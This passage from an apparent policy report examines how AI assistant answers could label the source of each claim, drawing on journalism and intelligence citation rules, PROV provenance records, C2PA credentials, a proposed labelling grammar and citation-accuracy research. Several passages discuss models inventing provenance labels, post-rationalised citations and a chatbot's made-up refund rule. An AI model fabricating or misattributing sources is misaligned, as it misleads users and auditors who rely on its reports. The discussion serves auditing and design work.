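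The word "depends" makes this stricter than most citation rules. ODNI provides a separate, optional list for material that is relevant but does not "expressly affect or support" the analysis. An analyst who reached a conclusion from memory and later found a report that agreed with it would misrepresent the report by citing it as something the conclusion depended on. A post-rationalised citation makes the same misrepresentation. ICD 206 is therefore a precedent for requiring labels to mark dependence, not just support, although analysts usually know which reports they used.

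The table applies both sets of rules to the payslip answer.

| Claim | News agency rules | ICD 203 and ICD 206 |
|---|---|---|
| The payslip shows £480 for 40 hours | Attribute to the payslip | Endnote to the payslip |
| The minimum wage is £12.71 | Attribution optional, as the rate is public | Endnote to the government page |
| The pay comes to £12.00 an hour | No attribution needed | Explain the method |
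| Employers must keep records for six years | Attribution optional, once checked | No endnote, as no judgment depends on it |
| The worker seems underpaid | Attribute to a named expert | Mark as a judgment and state the assumptions |

Neither system would reliably label the records claim. The news agencies' rules treat it as public information, and ICD 206 requires an endnote only for a source that the text cites or the analysis depends on. ODNI covers an analyst's own knowledge only indirectly, by asking that the summary of sources mention any subject expertise behind the assessment. Journalists and analysts are expected to look such things up, so these rules had little need for a category like training memory, which a rule for AI assistants would have to add.

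In ICD 206, ODNI also warns against exhaustive lists of sources and lets agencies apply for exemptions. In an emergency, analysts can send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Agencies must remove the sourcing from any report meant for the public, so the citations are for officials who can retrieve the original documents. ODNI also publishes a machine-readable format for the citations, partly so that the people who collect intelligence can see how often analysts use it.

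### How well do the agencies follow their rules?

Each intelligence agency must review a selection of its reports against ICD 203 and send ODNI an annual update. Analysts who think a report breaks the standards can complain to an ombuds office. A law passed in December 2022 also requires agencies to tell Congress whether all their analysts have completed annual training in the standards.

The published evidence is mostly about whether these checks happened. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined US Cyber Command and the intelligence centres of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The three centres kept their review boards running at a reduced level during the pandemic. Cyber Command, which was not formally required to run a board, held no reviews from March 2020 to March 2023. New analysts at the centres and military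 analysts at Cyber Command missed training in the standards during the pandemic. The inspector general found that no minimum number of reviews was required, and the published report redacts how many took place.

None of this shows how often analysts present an assumption as information or leave out a source. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2023) does not help, because its public notice mentions one recommendation but includes neither the recommendation itself nor the findings. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, also criticised the scale that reviewers use to score reports. ICD 203 and ICD 206 therefore show that a large organisation can write detailed labelling rules and train people to follow them, but they do not yet provide public evidence that the resulting labels are accurate.

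### Newsroom enforcement and accuracy

AP (2024) warns that breaches of its standards can lead to dismissal, and Reuters may hold or drop a story if the reporter won't tell a supervisor who the source is. Reuters also warns that repeating a defamatory quotation can make the agency as liable as the person who said it, and that some courts treat a source whom a journalist won't identify as no source at all.

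Outside bodies provide another check. In the UK, member publications of the press regulator IPSO must distinguish comment, conjecture and fact, and correct significant inaccuracies. The International Fact-Checking Network uses external assessors to judge whether fact-checking organisations are open about their sources and corrections, and has found Reuters' fact-checking unit compliant. Outside assessors could examine AI assistants in a similar way, although it would be harder to review an assistant's new answers to each user than the manageable number of articles a fact-checker publishes.

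Even with these checks, newspapers make many mistakes. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people cited in 14 US newspapers. These sources found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. The figure doesn't measure only factual errors, because some complaints were matters of opinion, such as what a story emphasized, and people can misremember what they told a reporter. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier examined 1,220 stories in which sources had identified factual errors. The ten newspapers that ran the stories had published corrections for 23 of them, fewer than 2%.

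Attribution did not prevent these errors, but it let Maier count them by asking the people named in the stories whether the reporter had got things right. Source labels that identified a particular page or document would let an auditor check an AI assistant's claims in a similar way. The low correction rate suggests that complaints are an unreliable way to find errors, since many readers and sources who notice an error never report it.

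### Does explaining the sourcing raise trust?

AP describes openness about sources as one of the strongest ways to build trust in its journalism, but experiments offer only mixed support. For *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet* (2014), Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord showed about 1,300 people in Sweden news stories with different transparency features, such as links and explanations of editorial choices. The features had almost no effect on how credible people found the story or its publisher.

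*Building Trust* (2019), a University of Texas study, reported a more favourable result. The researchers added a box to news articles to explain why and how the journalists had done the story. Readers who saw the box rated the news organisation higher on 11 of 12 measures of trust than readers of the same article without it. The box may have worked better because it was harder to miss and used ordinary language. Because it described the story as a whole, the result is weak evidence about marks on individual sentences.

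Source labels should direct readers' doubt to the claims that need checking, not aim to raise trust. A label that made the worker trust every claim in the payslip answer more would do harm if one of the claims were false. Neither experiment measured whether readers became better at telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones.

### Asking where a claim came from

Attribution rules work partly because an editor can ask a reporter "Who told you that?" and expect an answer. Reuters requires reporters to keep their notes for at least two years. It also tells them not to turn notes typed during a phone call directly into the story, because that destroys the evidence of what the source said. Intelligence agencies must keep a record of any source that might disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, for at least a year. These records give a checker something to consult if the reporter or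 analyst forgets or lies.

The software's logs can record which pages the assistant retrieved, much as a reporter's notebook records sources, but they can't show where a claim from training memory came from. Such a claim resembles one from an anonymous source in that the reader doesn't get a name. However, a reporter who protects a source knows who it is and can tell an editor in confidence, while a company may have nobody who can say where its model got "six years." The company can ask the model, but the accuracy of such self-reports is uncertain.

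US intelligence agencies have responded to this problem by holding staff accountable for any analysis that draws on AI. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets this rule and also requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Federal News Network reports that a separate standard from December 2024 explains how analysts should cite generative AI. Analysts treat the AI's answer as one more source and have to defend the decision to use it. The worker with the payslip receives the assistant's answer directly, without an analyst or editor in between.

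## Machine-readable provenance records

A provenance record is a machine-readable account of what went into a piece of data, which process produced it and who was responsible. If the assistant's software attached one to each answer, an auditor or another program could do some of an editor's checking. ODNI's format for analysts' citations is a specialised example. The best-known general format is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published in 2013.

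### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds every record from three types of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a number or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program. Relations link these items, and six of these relations matter most for source labels.

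| Relation | What it records | Payslip example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | An activity began to draw on an entity | The division took in £480 |
| Generation | An activity finished producing an entity | The division produced £12.00 |
| Derivation | An earlier entity shaped a later one | £12.00 came from £480 and 40 hours |
| Quotation | A derivation made by copying | The assistant copied £480 from the payslip |
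| Primary source | A derivation from material by someone with direct knowledge | The guidance page took its rate from the regulations |
| Attribution | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The assistant is responsible for the hourly claim |

In PROV, use does not imply derivation. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, an assistant might fetch six web pages and draw on only one, and its software could truthfully record all six as used. Recording a derivation makes a stronger claim, and PROV has no test for when one exists. Moreau and Missier leave that to "unspecified means", so whoever writes the record has to decide.

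Because PROV entities have fixed aspects, a web page that changes is awkward to cite. The government's minimum wage page showed a different rate before April 2026 and will presumably change again. PROV's specialization relation handles this by linking a page as it stood on one date to the page in general. A record for the rate claim should name the dated version. Otherwise, an auditor who opens the link a year later may find a different figure and wrongly conclude that the assistant misread the page.

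### The hourly claim as a record

PROV has a notation for people to read. In that notation, a record for the claim that the pay comes to £12.00 an hour could look like this:

```
1   entity(payslip)
2   entity(pay, [prov:value=480])
3   entity(hours, [prov:value=40])
4   wasDerivedFrom(pay, payslip, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])
5   wasDerivedFrom(hours, payslip, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])
6   activity(division)
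7   used(division, pay, -, [prov:role="dividend"])
8   used(division, hours, -, [prov:role="divisor"])
9   entity(hourly, [prov:value=12])
10  wasGeneratedBy(hourly, division, -)
11  wasDerivedFrom(hourly, pay)
12  wasDerivedFrom(hourly, hours)
13  agent(assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
14  wasAttributedTo(hourly, assistant)
```

Line 1 introduces the payslip, and lines 2 and 3 introduce the two figures with their values. Lines 4 and 5 record that the assistant copied both figures from the payslip. Line 6 introduces the division, and lines 7 and 8 give its inputs and their roles, which a program needs to tell 480 ÷ 40 from 40 ÷ 480. The dashes in lines 7, 8 and 10 stand for times the writer left out. Line 9 introduces the result, and line 10 ties it to the division. Lines 11 and 12 add that the result depended on both figures, which the earlier lines do not establish. Lines 13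 and 14 name the assistant as the agent responsible. Another line could record that the assistant acted on behalf of the company that runs it, in which case the company keeps some responsibility for the result, though PROV doesn't specify how much.

A program can redo this calculation without interpreting the answer's prose. It would also detect the division error in the government's guidance if that guidance had a similar record.

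Two entities can have the same value but different histories. Moreau and Missier record the number 4 once as the length of the string "abcd" and once as the sum of 3 and 1. Likewise, a model might write "£12.00 an hour" without calling the calculator, because the division is easy. A record containing line 10 would then be wrong even though the figure was right.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem. This one contains the worker's pay, and it might be passed along if the worker forwards the answer to a colleague. In its guidance on publishing provenance, W3C warns that the history of a public document may need to stay private because it can show who had access to sensitive material. A visible label such as "your document" reveals much less.

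### A claim with no document to name

The claim that employers must keep pay records for six years came from training memory. The most that the software can honestly record is roughly this:

```
1   entity(period, [prov:value="six years"])
2   entity(weights)
3   activity(writing)
4   used(writing, weights, -)
5   wasGeneratedBy(period, writing, -)
6   wasDerivedFrom(period, weights)
```

Every line of the record is true, but the same lines would fit any sentence the model produced from memory, including one it made up. The company could add that the weights derive from a training collection, and PROV allows a collection with unlisted contents. An auditor still couldn't use the record to find a text about pay records.

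In PROV, a primary source relation is a kind of derivation, so listing regulation 59, which sets the six-year period, as a primary source would record the model's claim as derived from the regulation. A careful human writer would cite the regulation, but the model's claim may have come from a payroll company's blog or from no particular text.

PROV has no good way to record that a claim's source is unknown. A writer can leave the entity out of a use relation, which amounts to recording that the activity used something, but a derivation has to name both entities. The writer could invent an identifier for "some unknown document", but that would imply that the document exists, and there was no such document behind the refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot invented. According to *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013), the dash in PROV's notation sometimes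 stands for an unknown item and sometimes for the absence of one. A source label needs to distinguish these two cases.

Developers can add their own types to PROV, the W3C provenance standard, so one company could mark a claim as "not looked up". Another might use "parametric" for the same thing, or "model knowledge" for both training memory and inference. PROV does not define these added types, so an auditor comparing the two companies would need a shared list of labels from another source.

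### Packaging one claim at a time

PROV can describe anything from a painting to a database. A nanopublication is a narrower format for a single scientific claim. Groth, Gibson and Velterop set out the idea in *The Anatomy of a Nanopublication* (2010), and biologists have used it to publish claims such as a link between a gene and a disease. Each nanopublication has three parts: the assertion, the evidence or method behind it, and a record of who published the nanopublication and when. The evidence part often uses PROV terms.

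For the rate claim, the assertion would be that the minimum wage for people aged 21 and over is £12.71 an hour. The evidence part would list the dated government page, and the publication part would list the assistant, its company and the time. Readers could then dispute the source and the figure separately, as Faller's analysis of Quechua would suggest.

Nanopublications work less well for the underpayment claim. They express assertions in a formal language of subjects, relations and objects, which suits facts about a wage rate or a gene. "It looks as though you are being underpaid" is hedged and rests on unstated assumptions, and software could turn it into a formal assertion but might drop the hedge or the assumptions.

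Recent work has instead applied PROV to larger units. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends PROV to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools. It records each call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response. This helps an engineer find the step at which a long automated task went wrong, but it is too coarse for source labels because one call may produce the whole payslip answer. The prompt for that call contains the payslip, the government page and the calculator's result, so all five claims would have the same recorded inputs.

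### Content Credentials for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, develops Content Credentials, which are records attached to a file. A credential lists facts such as which program made the file and which other files went into it, along with a digital fingerprint of the content. The issuer then signs the list. If someone later changes the file, it no longer matches the fingerprint, and changing the list invalidates the signature.

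C2PA designed the system mainly for photographs and video, but it also covers text. A publisher can put a credential inside a PDF or hide one in plain text using invisible characters, as the specification describes. A credential in plain text breaks easily. If someone copies one sentence of an answer into an email, the invisible characters may be left behind. Even if they are copied too, the credential's fingerprint no longer matches the shortened text.

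Signing each sentence separately would partly solve that problem, but it would not give the sentences source labels. The signature on "Employers must keep pay records for at least six years" would show that a particular company's assistant wrote the sentence, which the worker already knew, and that nobody has altered it. A credential can also record that software edited a particular passage, or list the government page among the answer's ingredients. These records describe how the text was made, but the standard fields do not link the figure £12.71 to that page.

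However, organisations can add their own fields to a credential. An assistant could put its source labels there, and the signature would then reveal any later change, such as from "not looked up" to "retrieved text". The signature would not show whether the labels were accurate when the company signed them.

### A proposal for labelling each assertion

*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a format in which each assertion carries a label from a fixed list. Morrison argues that phrases such as "I believe" and "according to" are a poor substitute because a model can learn to produce them without consulting anything.

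Each label has four fields, the last two of them optional:

- the stretch of text that makes the assertion
- an identifier for the type of source that corroborated it
- an identifier for the particular observation, so that someone can repeat it
- the time of the observation

In Morrison's example, the assertion is that a file called CHANGELOG.md contains an entry dated 25 May 2026. The label gives the source type as a file the model read, along with a fingerprint and the time of reading. The August 2026 text allows eight identifiers:

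| Identifier | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| substrate.git.log | The change history of a software project |
| substrate.grep | A text search through files |
| substrate.code.read | The contents of a file |
| substrate.fs.mtime | The time when a file last changed |
| substrate.mcp.brief | A reply from an outside service, through a common protocol for connecting models to tools |
| substrate.do.sse-count | The number of subscribers to a live data channel |
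| substrate.unix.peercred | The operating system's record of who is at the other end of a local connection |
| unverified-inference | No listed source corroborated the assertion |

The last identifier is one of two states for uncorroborated claims. The other, "decayed-to-uncertainty", means that the system checked a source, but the observation became too old before the model wrote the assertion. This state is missing from the list of eight, although other parts of the text allow it. Morrison insists that neither state is a confidence score, so they don't mix source with certainty the way the Turkish endings do.

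The label "unverified-inference" is nevertheless too broad. Morrison starts from three situations that look the same to a reader: the model consulted no source, consulted one that supported the claim, or consulted one that did not and made the claim anyway. Under the published definitions, the first and third get the same label. The worker would want to know if the assistant had opened the regulations, found nothing about six years and kept the sentence.

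The identifiers also record what corroborated a claim, not where the model got it. If the model recalled a claim from training and then matched it against a file, the claim would carry the file's label. That is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the claim holds up, but it would make a post-rationalised citation acceptable.

### Counting sources

Morrison suggests that the recipient of an answer should count the types of source behind an assertion before acting on it. Two distinct types are enough if the action affects only the recipient's own systems, but three are needed if it affects anyone else, as a payment or a policy decision would. A label without a time does not count. For a label to count towards the three, the recipient must also repeat the observation and confirm it, which is impossible for a subscriber count that keeps changing or a connection that has closed.

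These thresholds give odd results for the payslip answer. Confronting an employer affects someone else, so the worker would need three types of source for the rate claim, even though one official page is enough to settle the legal rate. Ten more web pages would still count as a single type. In a software project, the thresholds can be too easy to meet. If one file contains a false statement, a model can find it by reading the file, searching for the words and looking at the change history. These are three distinct, repeatable types of source, but they all trace back to the same mistake. Morrison leaves it to the recipient to choose sources that are independent of each other.

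Morrison acknowledges that a system can fabricate labels, because nothing in the format ties a label to a real observation. Morrison therefore says recipients must not treat a label as "evidence of corroboration" unless they check for themselves. The threshold of three requires this check, but the threshold of two does not, so a model could meet the threshold of two by inventing two labels with recent timestamps.

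A companion memo helps explain the vocabulary. *Substrate-Observation as an Alternative to Envelope Coordination for Concurrent Sessions* (Morrison, 2026) describes how several AI agents working for one person can avoid interfering with each other by watching file times, local connections and subscriber counts. The labelling format supplies the terms for recording those observations, but public answers need other terms. The payslip might just qualify as a file, and the government page would count only if the assistant reached it through the right kind of service. The division, the six-year rule and the underpayment claim would all be labelled "unverified-inference", so the worker would see the same label on a calculation that takes seconds to check and on a legal duty that nobody looked up.

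The proposal also has little formal standing, as it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF lists Morrison's draft as an individual submission, not backed by a working group. The August text is the third version and expires on 27 February 2027. The companion memo of 21 October already cites a fifth version. Alter Meridian (2026), Morrison's company, has filed a patent disclosure covering the first version and promises a royalty-free licence, which ends for anyone who sues over patents.

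### Open and closed lists of labels

Morrison's strongest contribution is the argument for a closed list of source types. If any developer could add a type, a company could invent one that its own system always satisfies, and recipients would have to either trust the new label or reject it and delay their work. Under Morrison's rule, software that doesn't recognize a source type's identifier treats the claim as unverified. New types can be added only in a new version of the list.

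PROV uses an open list, which suits a format meant for museums as well as databases. An open list is a bad choice for labels that the public has to read, since every company would have its own words and a reason to prefer flattering ones. With a closed list, a new kind of source, such as notes saved from earlier conversations, counts as unverified until it is added, though that error at least makes readers more careful.

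A rule could set a few standard visible labels, including "not looked up" and "source unknown", and let companies use PROV to record the details for each label. An auditor could then compare labels across assistants and open the record to see which page or calculation each label refers to.

### Well-formed records can be false

Software can check whether a PROV record is "valid", which Cheney and colleagues define in the limited sense of giving a consistent history. A record fails if, for example, an activity uses a file before the file existed, or one identifier refers to both an activity and an entity. They compare validity to consistency in logic. W3C's formal account of PROV makes the comparison exact, since valid records correspond to satisfiable theories, meaning that at least one possible history would fit them. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides designed an online service, ProvValidator,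 that runs these checks.

The history that fits need not be the real one. Suppose the assistant wrote "six years" from training memory, and its software then recorded this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(period, guidance_page)
```

The line is valid PROV, and it would still be valid if the second item were an unrelated document. Cheney and colleagues don't require records to be valid, but they recommend that software produce valid records, and they allow recipients to reject invalid ones.

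W3C recognises that corrupted provenance can lead people and programs to harmful conclusions. It recommends protecting records against tampering, for instance by checking signatures, and keeping provenance for the provenance itself. PROV allows this by packaging a set of statements as a bundle, an entity with its own author and date. An auditor can therefore see whether the company or an independent tester wrote the line about the guidance page, which helps the auditor decide whom to believe. Signed logs would make it harder to rewrite the record later, but a company can still sign a false statement.

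A rule could still require records in which errors are easier to detect. PROV lets a writer record a derivation in one short line, as above, or in a full form that also identifies the activity behind it and gives the times when that activity began using the source and finished producing the result. By definition, an entity cannot affect an activity that has not yet begun to use it. If assistants had to give the full form, with times taken from the software's logs, an auditor could spot any page that the software fetched only after the model had written the claim. The times would not reveal whether the model ignored a page it had been given. Detecting that requires experiments on the model.

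## Dividing an answer into claims and checking their support

Labeling the source of each claim requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins. Researchers who check AI answers for errors have the same problem, because they split an answer into pieces and compare each piece with a source. Their methods can split the same answer into very different numbers of pieces, which changes the percentages an auditor might report.

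### Sentences and smaller claims

Sentences are the easiest unit for software to find, but one sentence can combine information from several sources. For example, the sentence "Your £480 for 40 hours comes to £12.00 an hour, which is below the £12.71 minimum" draws on a payslip, a calculator and a government page, so any single label would be wrong for part of it.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims avoids this, but the splitting has no obvious stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits naturally into one claim per state, but one could continue to "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

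Metropolitansky and Larson ran four claim-extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Of the claims they then checked, 27,717 came from a method called DnD and only 7,420 from one called VeriScore. VeriScore captured 56% of the checkable details, so an auditor relying on it would miss the other 44%. DnD captured 92%, but it also turned about four in five uncheckable remarks into claims.

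Small claims can also lose necessary context. If a podcast about electric cars mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, an extractor may produce "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly mark the claim false. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts conflicted for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine.

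Rigid splitting also makes automatic checkers less accurate. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had a model look for evidence on each part. On one standard fact-checking test, a small model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model rechecked the evidence against the whole claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%.

A better approach is to keep a claim's conditions attached to it. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) use the example of a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a method that treats the sentence as one claim gives it zero. TriQua checks the population figure and its two conditions together but scores them separately, so the sentence gets two out of three. The rate claim in the payslip answer also needs its conditions,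 because "the minimum wage is £12.71" is false for many workers without "aged 21 and over" and a date.

### Opinions and omissions

People disagree about which sentences contain a factual claim. For Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three annotators, including one of the two authors, sorted 6,490 sentences from the Copilot answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.44 when they first practised but had reached 0.72 by the last round. They found factual claims in 63% of the sentences. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) sets a much broader rule, requiring a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". It exempts only remarks such as statements about the assistant itself and questions to the user. The news agencies' rules are far less strict and let reporters leave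 established facts unattributed.

A standard should exempt an opinion from labeling only if the assistant did not take it from somebody else. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, removes the parts of a sentence that nobody can verify. In their example of a sentence about the iconic American flag, the number of stars is checkable and "iconic" is not. But suppose an assistant calls a hotel charming because a review did. "A reviewer called the hotel charming" is a checkable claim with a retrieved source. If all opinions were exempt, the assistant could avoid labeling this claim by leaving out the reviewer.

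Omissions are harder to handle because there is no text to label. An answer that gave the £12.71 rate but not the lower one for workers aged 18 to 20 would lead many 19-year-olds to conclude that they were underpaid. Splitting the answer into claims would not reveal the problem, since each claim could be true and well supported. Dey and Collomosse have a category for evidence that seems to support a claim until the reader sees the missing context, but they say their method does not solve the problem of omissions. A labelling rule probably can't solve it either, except by requiring assistants to state the assumptions behind their conclusions.

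### Three measures and a worked example

Coverage is the share of claims that carry a source label. Liu, Zhang and Liang defined two further measures, which apply to citations:

- coverage = claims with a source label ÷ all claims in the answer
- citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a source
- citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

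Suppose the payslip answer labels all five claims but has only one citation, which links the rate claim to the government page. Coverage is 100%, citation precision is 100% and citation recall is 20%. The low recall is partly unfair, because the hourly claim has no document to cite. Citation recall is therefore a poor test of whether a company has complied with a labelling rule.

The choice of unit affects all three measures. For example, an answer might have ten sentences, two of which each contain one unsupported claim. The table shows how much of that answer is supported, depending on how an auditor counts. The last row assumes that only the supported sentences are split further.

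| Unit | Number in the answer | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sentence | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Claim | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| Smaller claim | 50 | 48 | 96% |

Every row describes the same answer, but under a rule requiring 90% support, it would fail if support were counted by sentence and pass if it were counted by claim. Coverage can instead be higher by sentence than by claim. If each sentence ends with one label, coverage is 100% by sentence, but it is 40% by claim if each label fits only one of the claims before it.

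A rule must therefore specify what counts as one claim, or companies will choose the definition that makes their results look best. For readers, each run of neighbouring claims that share a source could carry one label. For auditors, the rule would also have to name the program that splits answers into claims, and its version. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues showing that the best claim size depends on the program that checks the claims, so regulators would need to choose the size and the checking program together.

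Sentence-level scoring can also penalise good citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims, where one source supports both and another supports only the second. The usual sentence-level method marks the second source as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation for the second claim.

Citation quality also depends on how much source text each citation covers. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long documents split into numbered chunks and asked them to cite the chunks they relied on. Citation scores were usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences, because a single sentence often lacked something the claim needed, such as the name of the person it was about. Chunk size also affected which model scored best. For claims that cited 16 to 31 sentences in total, a small Llama model beat a much larger one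 by 0.536 to 0.398 with two-sentence chunks but lost to it with four-sentence chunks. A reader can check one sentence faster than a paragraph, so an assistant might cite the paragraph and highlight the key sentence in it.

### Judging whether a source supports a claim

Human raters usually read the cited text and ask whether they could fairly say "According to this source" before the claim. An entailment model automates this by predicting whether the claim follows from the passage. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a widely used test that joins all the passages a sentence cites and runs an entailment model on the combined text. Neither method can detect whether the claim actually came from the passage.

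Small entailment models make many mistakes. Metropolitansky and Larson used one to test whether 80 extracted claims followed from their original sentences. Its results differed from the researchers' judgments on 32 claims in one setup and 12 in another, while those of GPT-4o, given a written prompt, differed on five. Many recent studies use large language models for such checks and call them judges.

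AI judges agree with people fairly well on some tasks. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classifies citation failures in AI search, a judge scored 0.788 to 0.879 against the majority view of three people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the AI judges agreed with one of them on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger set. One judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that this person had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the judge's stricter view of overstatement, which has no sharp boundary.

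Support is harder to check in specialist material. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts assess AI-written reports on scientific questions. The experts and the judge agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. When experts compared reports on topics near their field, they agreed with the judge about citation recall 63% of the time, but only 53% when they had written the questions about their own research. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know a literature well have firmer expectations of how fully a source should support a claim. An employment lawyer might likewise reject a citation that an ordinary rater would accept.

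Errors on single claims matter less for an overall score if they cancel out. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a judge's verdicts on 99 claims were split equally between supported, refuted and undecided. A human expert disagreed with some of the verdicts but counted a similar number of supported claims, 37 compared with the judge's 33. Errors don't cancel out in this way when most claims in an answer are supported and the judge is equally likely to be wrong about either kind. In the worked example, a judge that was wrong about one in ten supported claims and one in ten unsupported ones would on average reject 2.3 of the 23 supported claims and accept 0.2 of the two unsupported ones, scoring the answer at about 84% instead of 92%. Auditors should measure how often their judge errs in each direction on a sample that people have checked, and use those rates to correct the total.

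### Quotation, compression and inference

A verdict of "supported" also hides how the assistant used the source. GenProve, the training method described earlier, has a model record this as it writes, and Wei and colleagues define its three relations as follows:

- **Quotation** copies the source's wording, with at most small grammatical changes.
- **Compression** shortens or summarises the source and keeps the important information.
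- **Inference** states a conclusion that one or more source sentences support, sometimes with a step of common sense.

The categories overlap somewhat. Wei and colleagues' formal definition of quotation includes close paraphrase, but paraphrase also appears under compression, so a reworded sentence of the same length could belong to either category.

To train the model, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE from questions, source documents and long reference answers. GPT-4o proposed links between answer sentences and source sentences, and three experts checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the relation between them was right. ReFInE has about 22,000 links, seven to eight per answer. Of these, 59% are quotation, 25% inference and 16% compression.

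In the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, learned to reproduce the reference answers with their links. In the second, it wrote several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning favoured those closer to the reference in both wording and links.

Wei and colleagues compared the result with 14 other models, which had instructions and an example but no training on ReFInE. The scores below, out of 100, combine precision and recall. A link counts only if the document, the sentence and the relation all match the reference.

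| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Even the trained model, GenProve, did less than half as well on inference as on quotation. It scored 92.4 when only the document had to match, so finding the right document was not the main difficulty. The low scores for Gemini and GPT-5 probably exaggerate their weakness, because a model got no credit if it cited a different but equally good sentence, or wrote "compression" where the experts preferred "inference". Both models are also well behind today's best. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any rule that relies on assistants to label their own inferences.

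A company that trained its assistant mainly to pass a labelling audit could make the assistant worse at answering questions. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct links, its overall link score rose from 51.2 to 60.3, but its answers became much less like the reference answers.

GenProve's three relations describe how a sentence was made, which may not be what a reader most needs to know. Sarkar and colleagues instead propose a list of relations designed around readers. If a source says that a cat sat on a mat, the answer "an animal sat on the mat" relies on the harmless assumption that a cat is an animal. If someone asks whether a company is doing well, the assistant has to choose what "well" means, and two sensible readers could choose differently. Under GenProve, both answers would count as inference, but only the second deserves much scrutiny.

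Sarkar and colleagues would keep a relation only if trained annotators can recognise it reliably and readers can use the distinction. They plan to draw candidate relations from linguistics and philosophy, test them with annotators and then build a benchmark, but they have not yet published the list. They also warn that the categories could multiply, because almost any inference arguably needs an unstated assumption. A labelling rule could avoid this by using a single "inference" label and having the assumption stated, as in the payslip conclusion rewritten to follow ICD 203.

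### A conclusion that neither source states

Suppose the payslip lists the £480 as pay before tax, and the assistant writes, "Your pay is below the minimum rate for workers aged 21 and over," citing the payslip and the government page. The payslip doesn't mention the minimum wage, and the government page doesn't mention this worker, but the conclusion follows from the two together.

Gao and colleagues' method handles this well if the entailment model can do the arithmetic. The two passages together support the claim, so citation recall is 100%. Removing either passage leaves the claim unsupported, so the method counts both citations as useful and precision is also 100%.

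Under Liu, Zhang and Liang's definitions, the score depends on the rater. They give credit for partial support, but in their example a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and each source states one of them. Neither document here states any part of the conclusion. A strict rater could therefore record "no support" for both citations, and precision would be 0% even though recall is 100%. A rule based on these measures should specify that a necessary premise counts as support.

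Combining sources can lead to what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork aggregation, where each source supports part of the claim but the sources describe different situations. If the payslip is from March 2026, the £12.71 rate did not yet apply, so the two documents don't show that the worker was underpaid. A checker that looks for a wage in one document and a minimum in the other could easily miss this. Dey and Collomosse added a final check of the evidence against the whole claim, which increased the share of properly supported verdicts in 10 of 12 tests.

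The assistant should label this claim as inference and link it to both documents, with their dates. A label such as "Inferred from your March 2026 payslip and the rates from April 2026" would let the worker notice the mismatch without special software.

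## Whether a claim came from the source it cites

A model might state a six-year rule from training memory and then cite the government's guidance on it. Checking whether the guidance supports the claim can't detect this kind of post-rationalised citation. Detecting it requires testing where the claim came from.

### Support and dependence

A claim depends on a source if it came from that source and would have been different had the source said something else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the assistant retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

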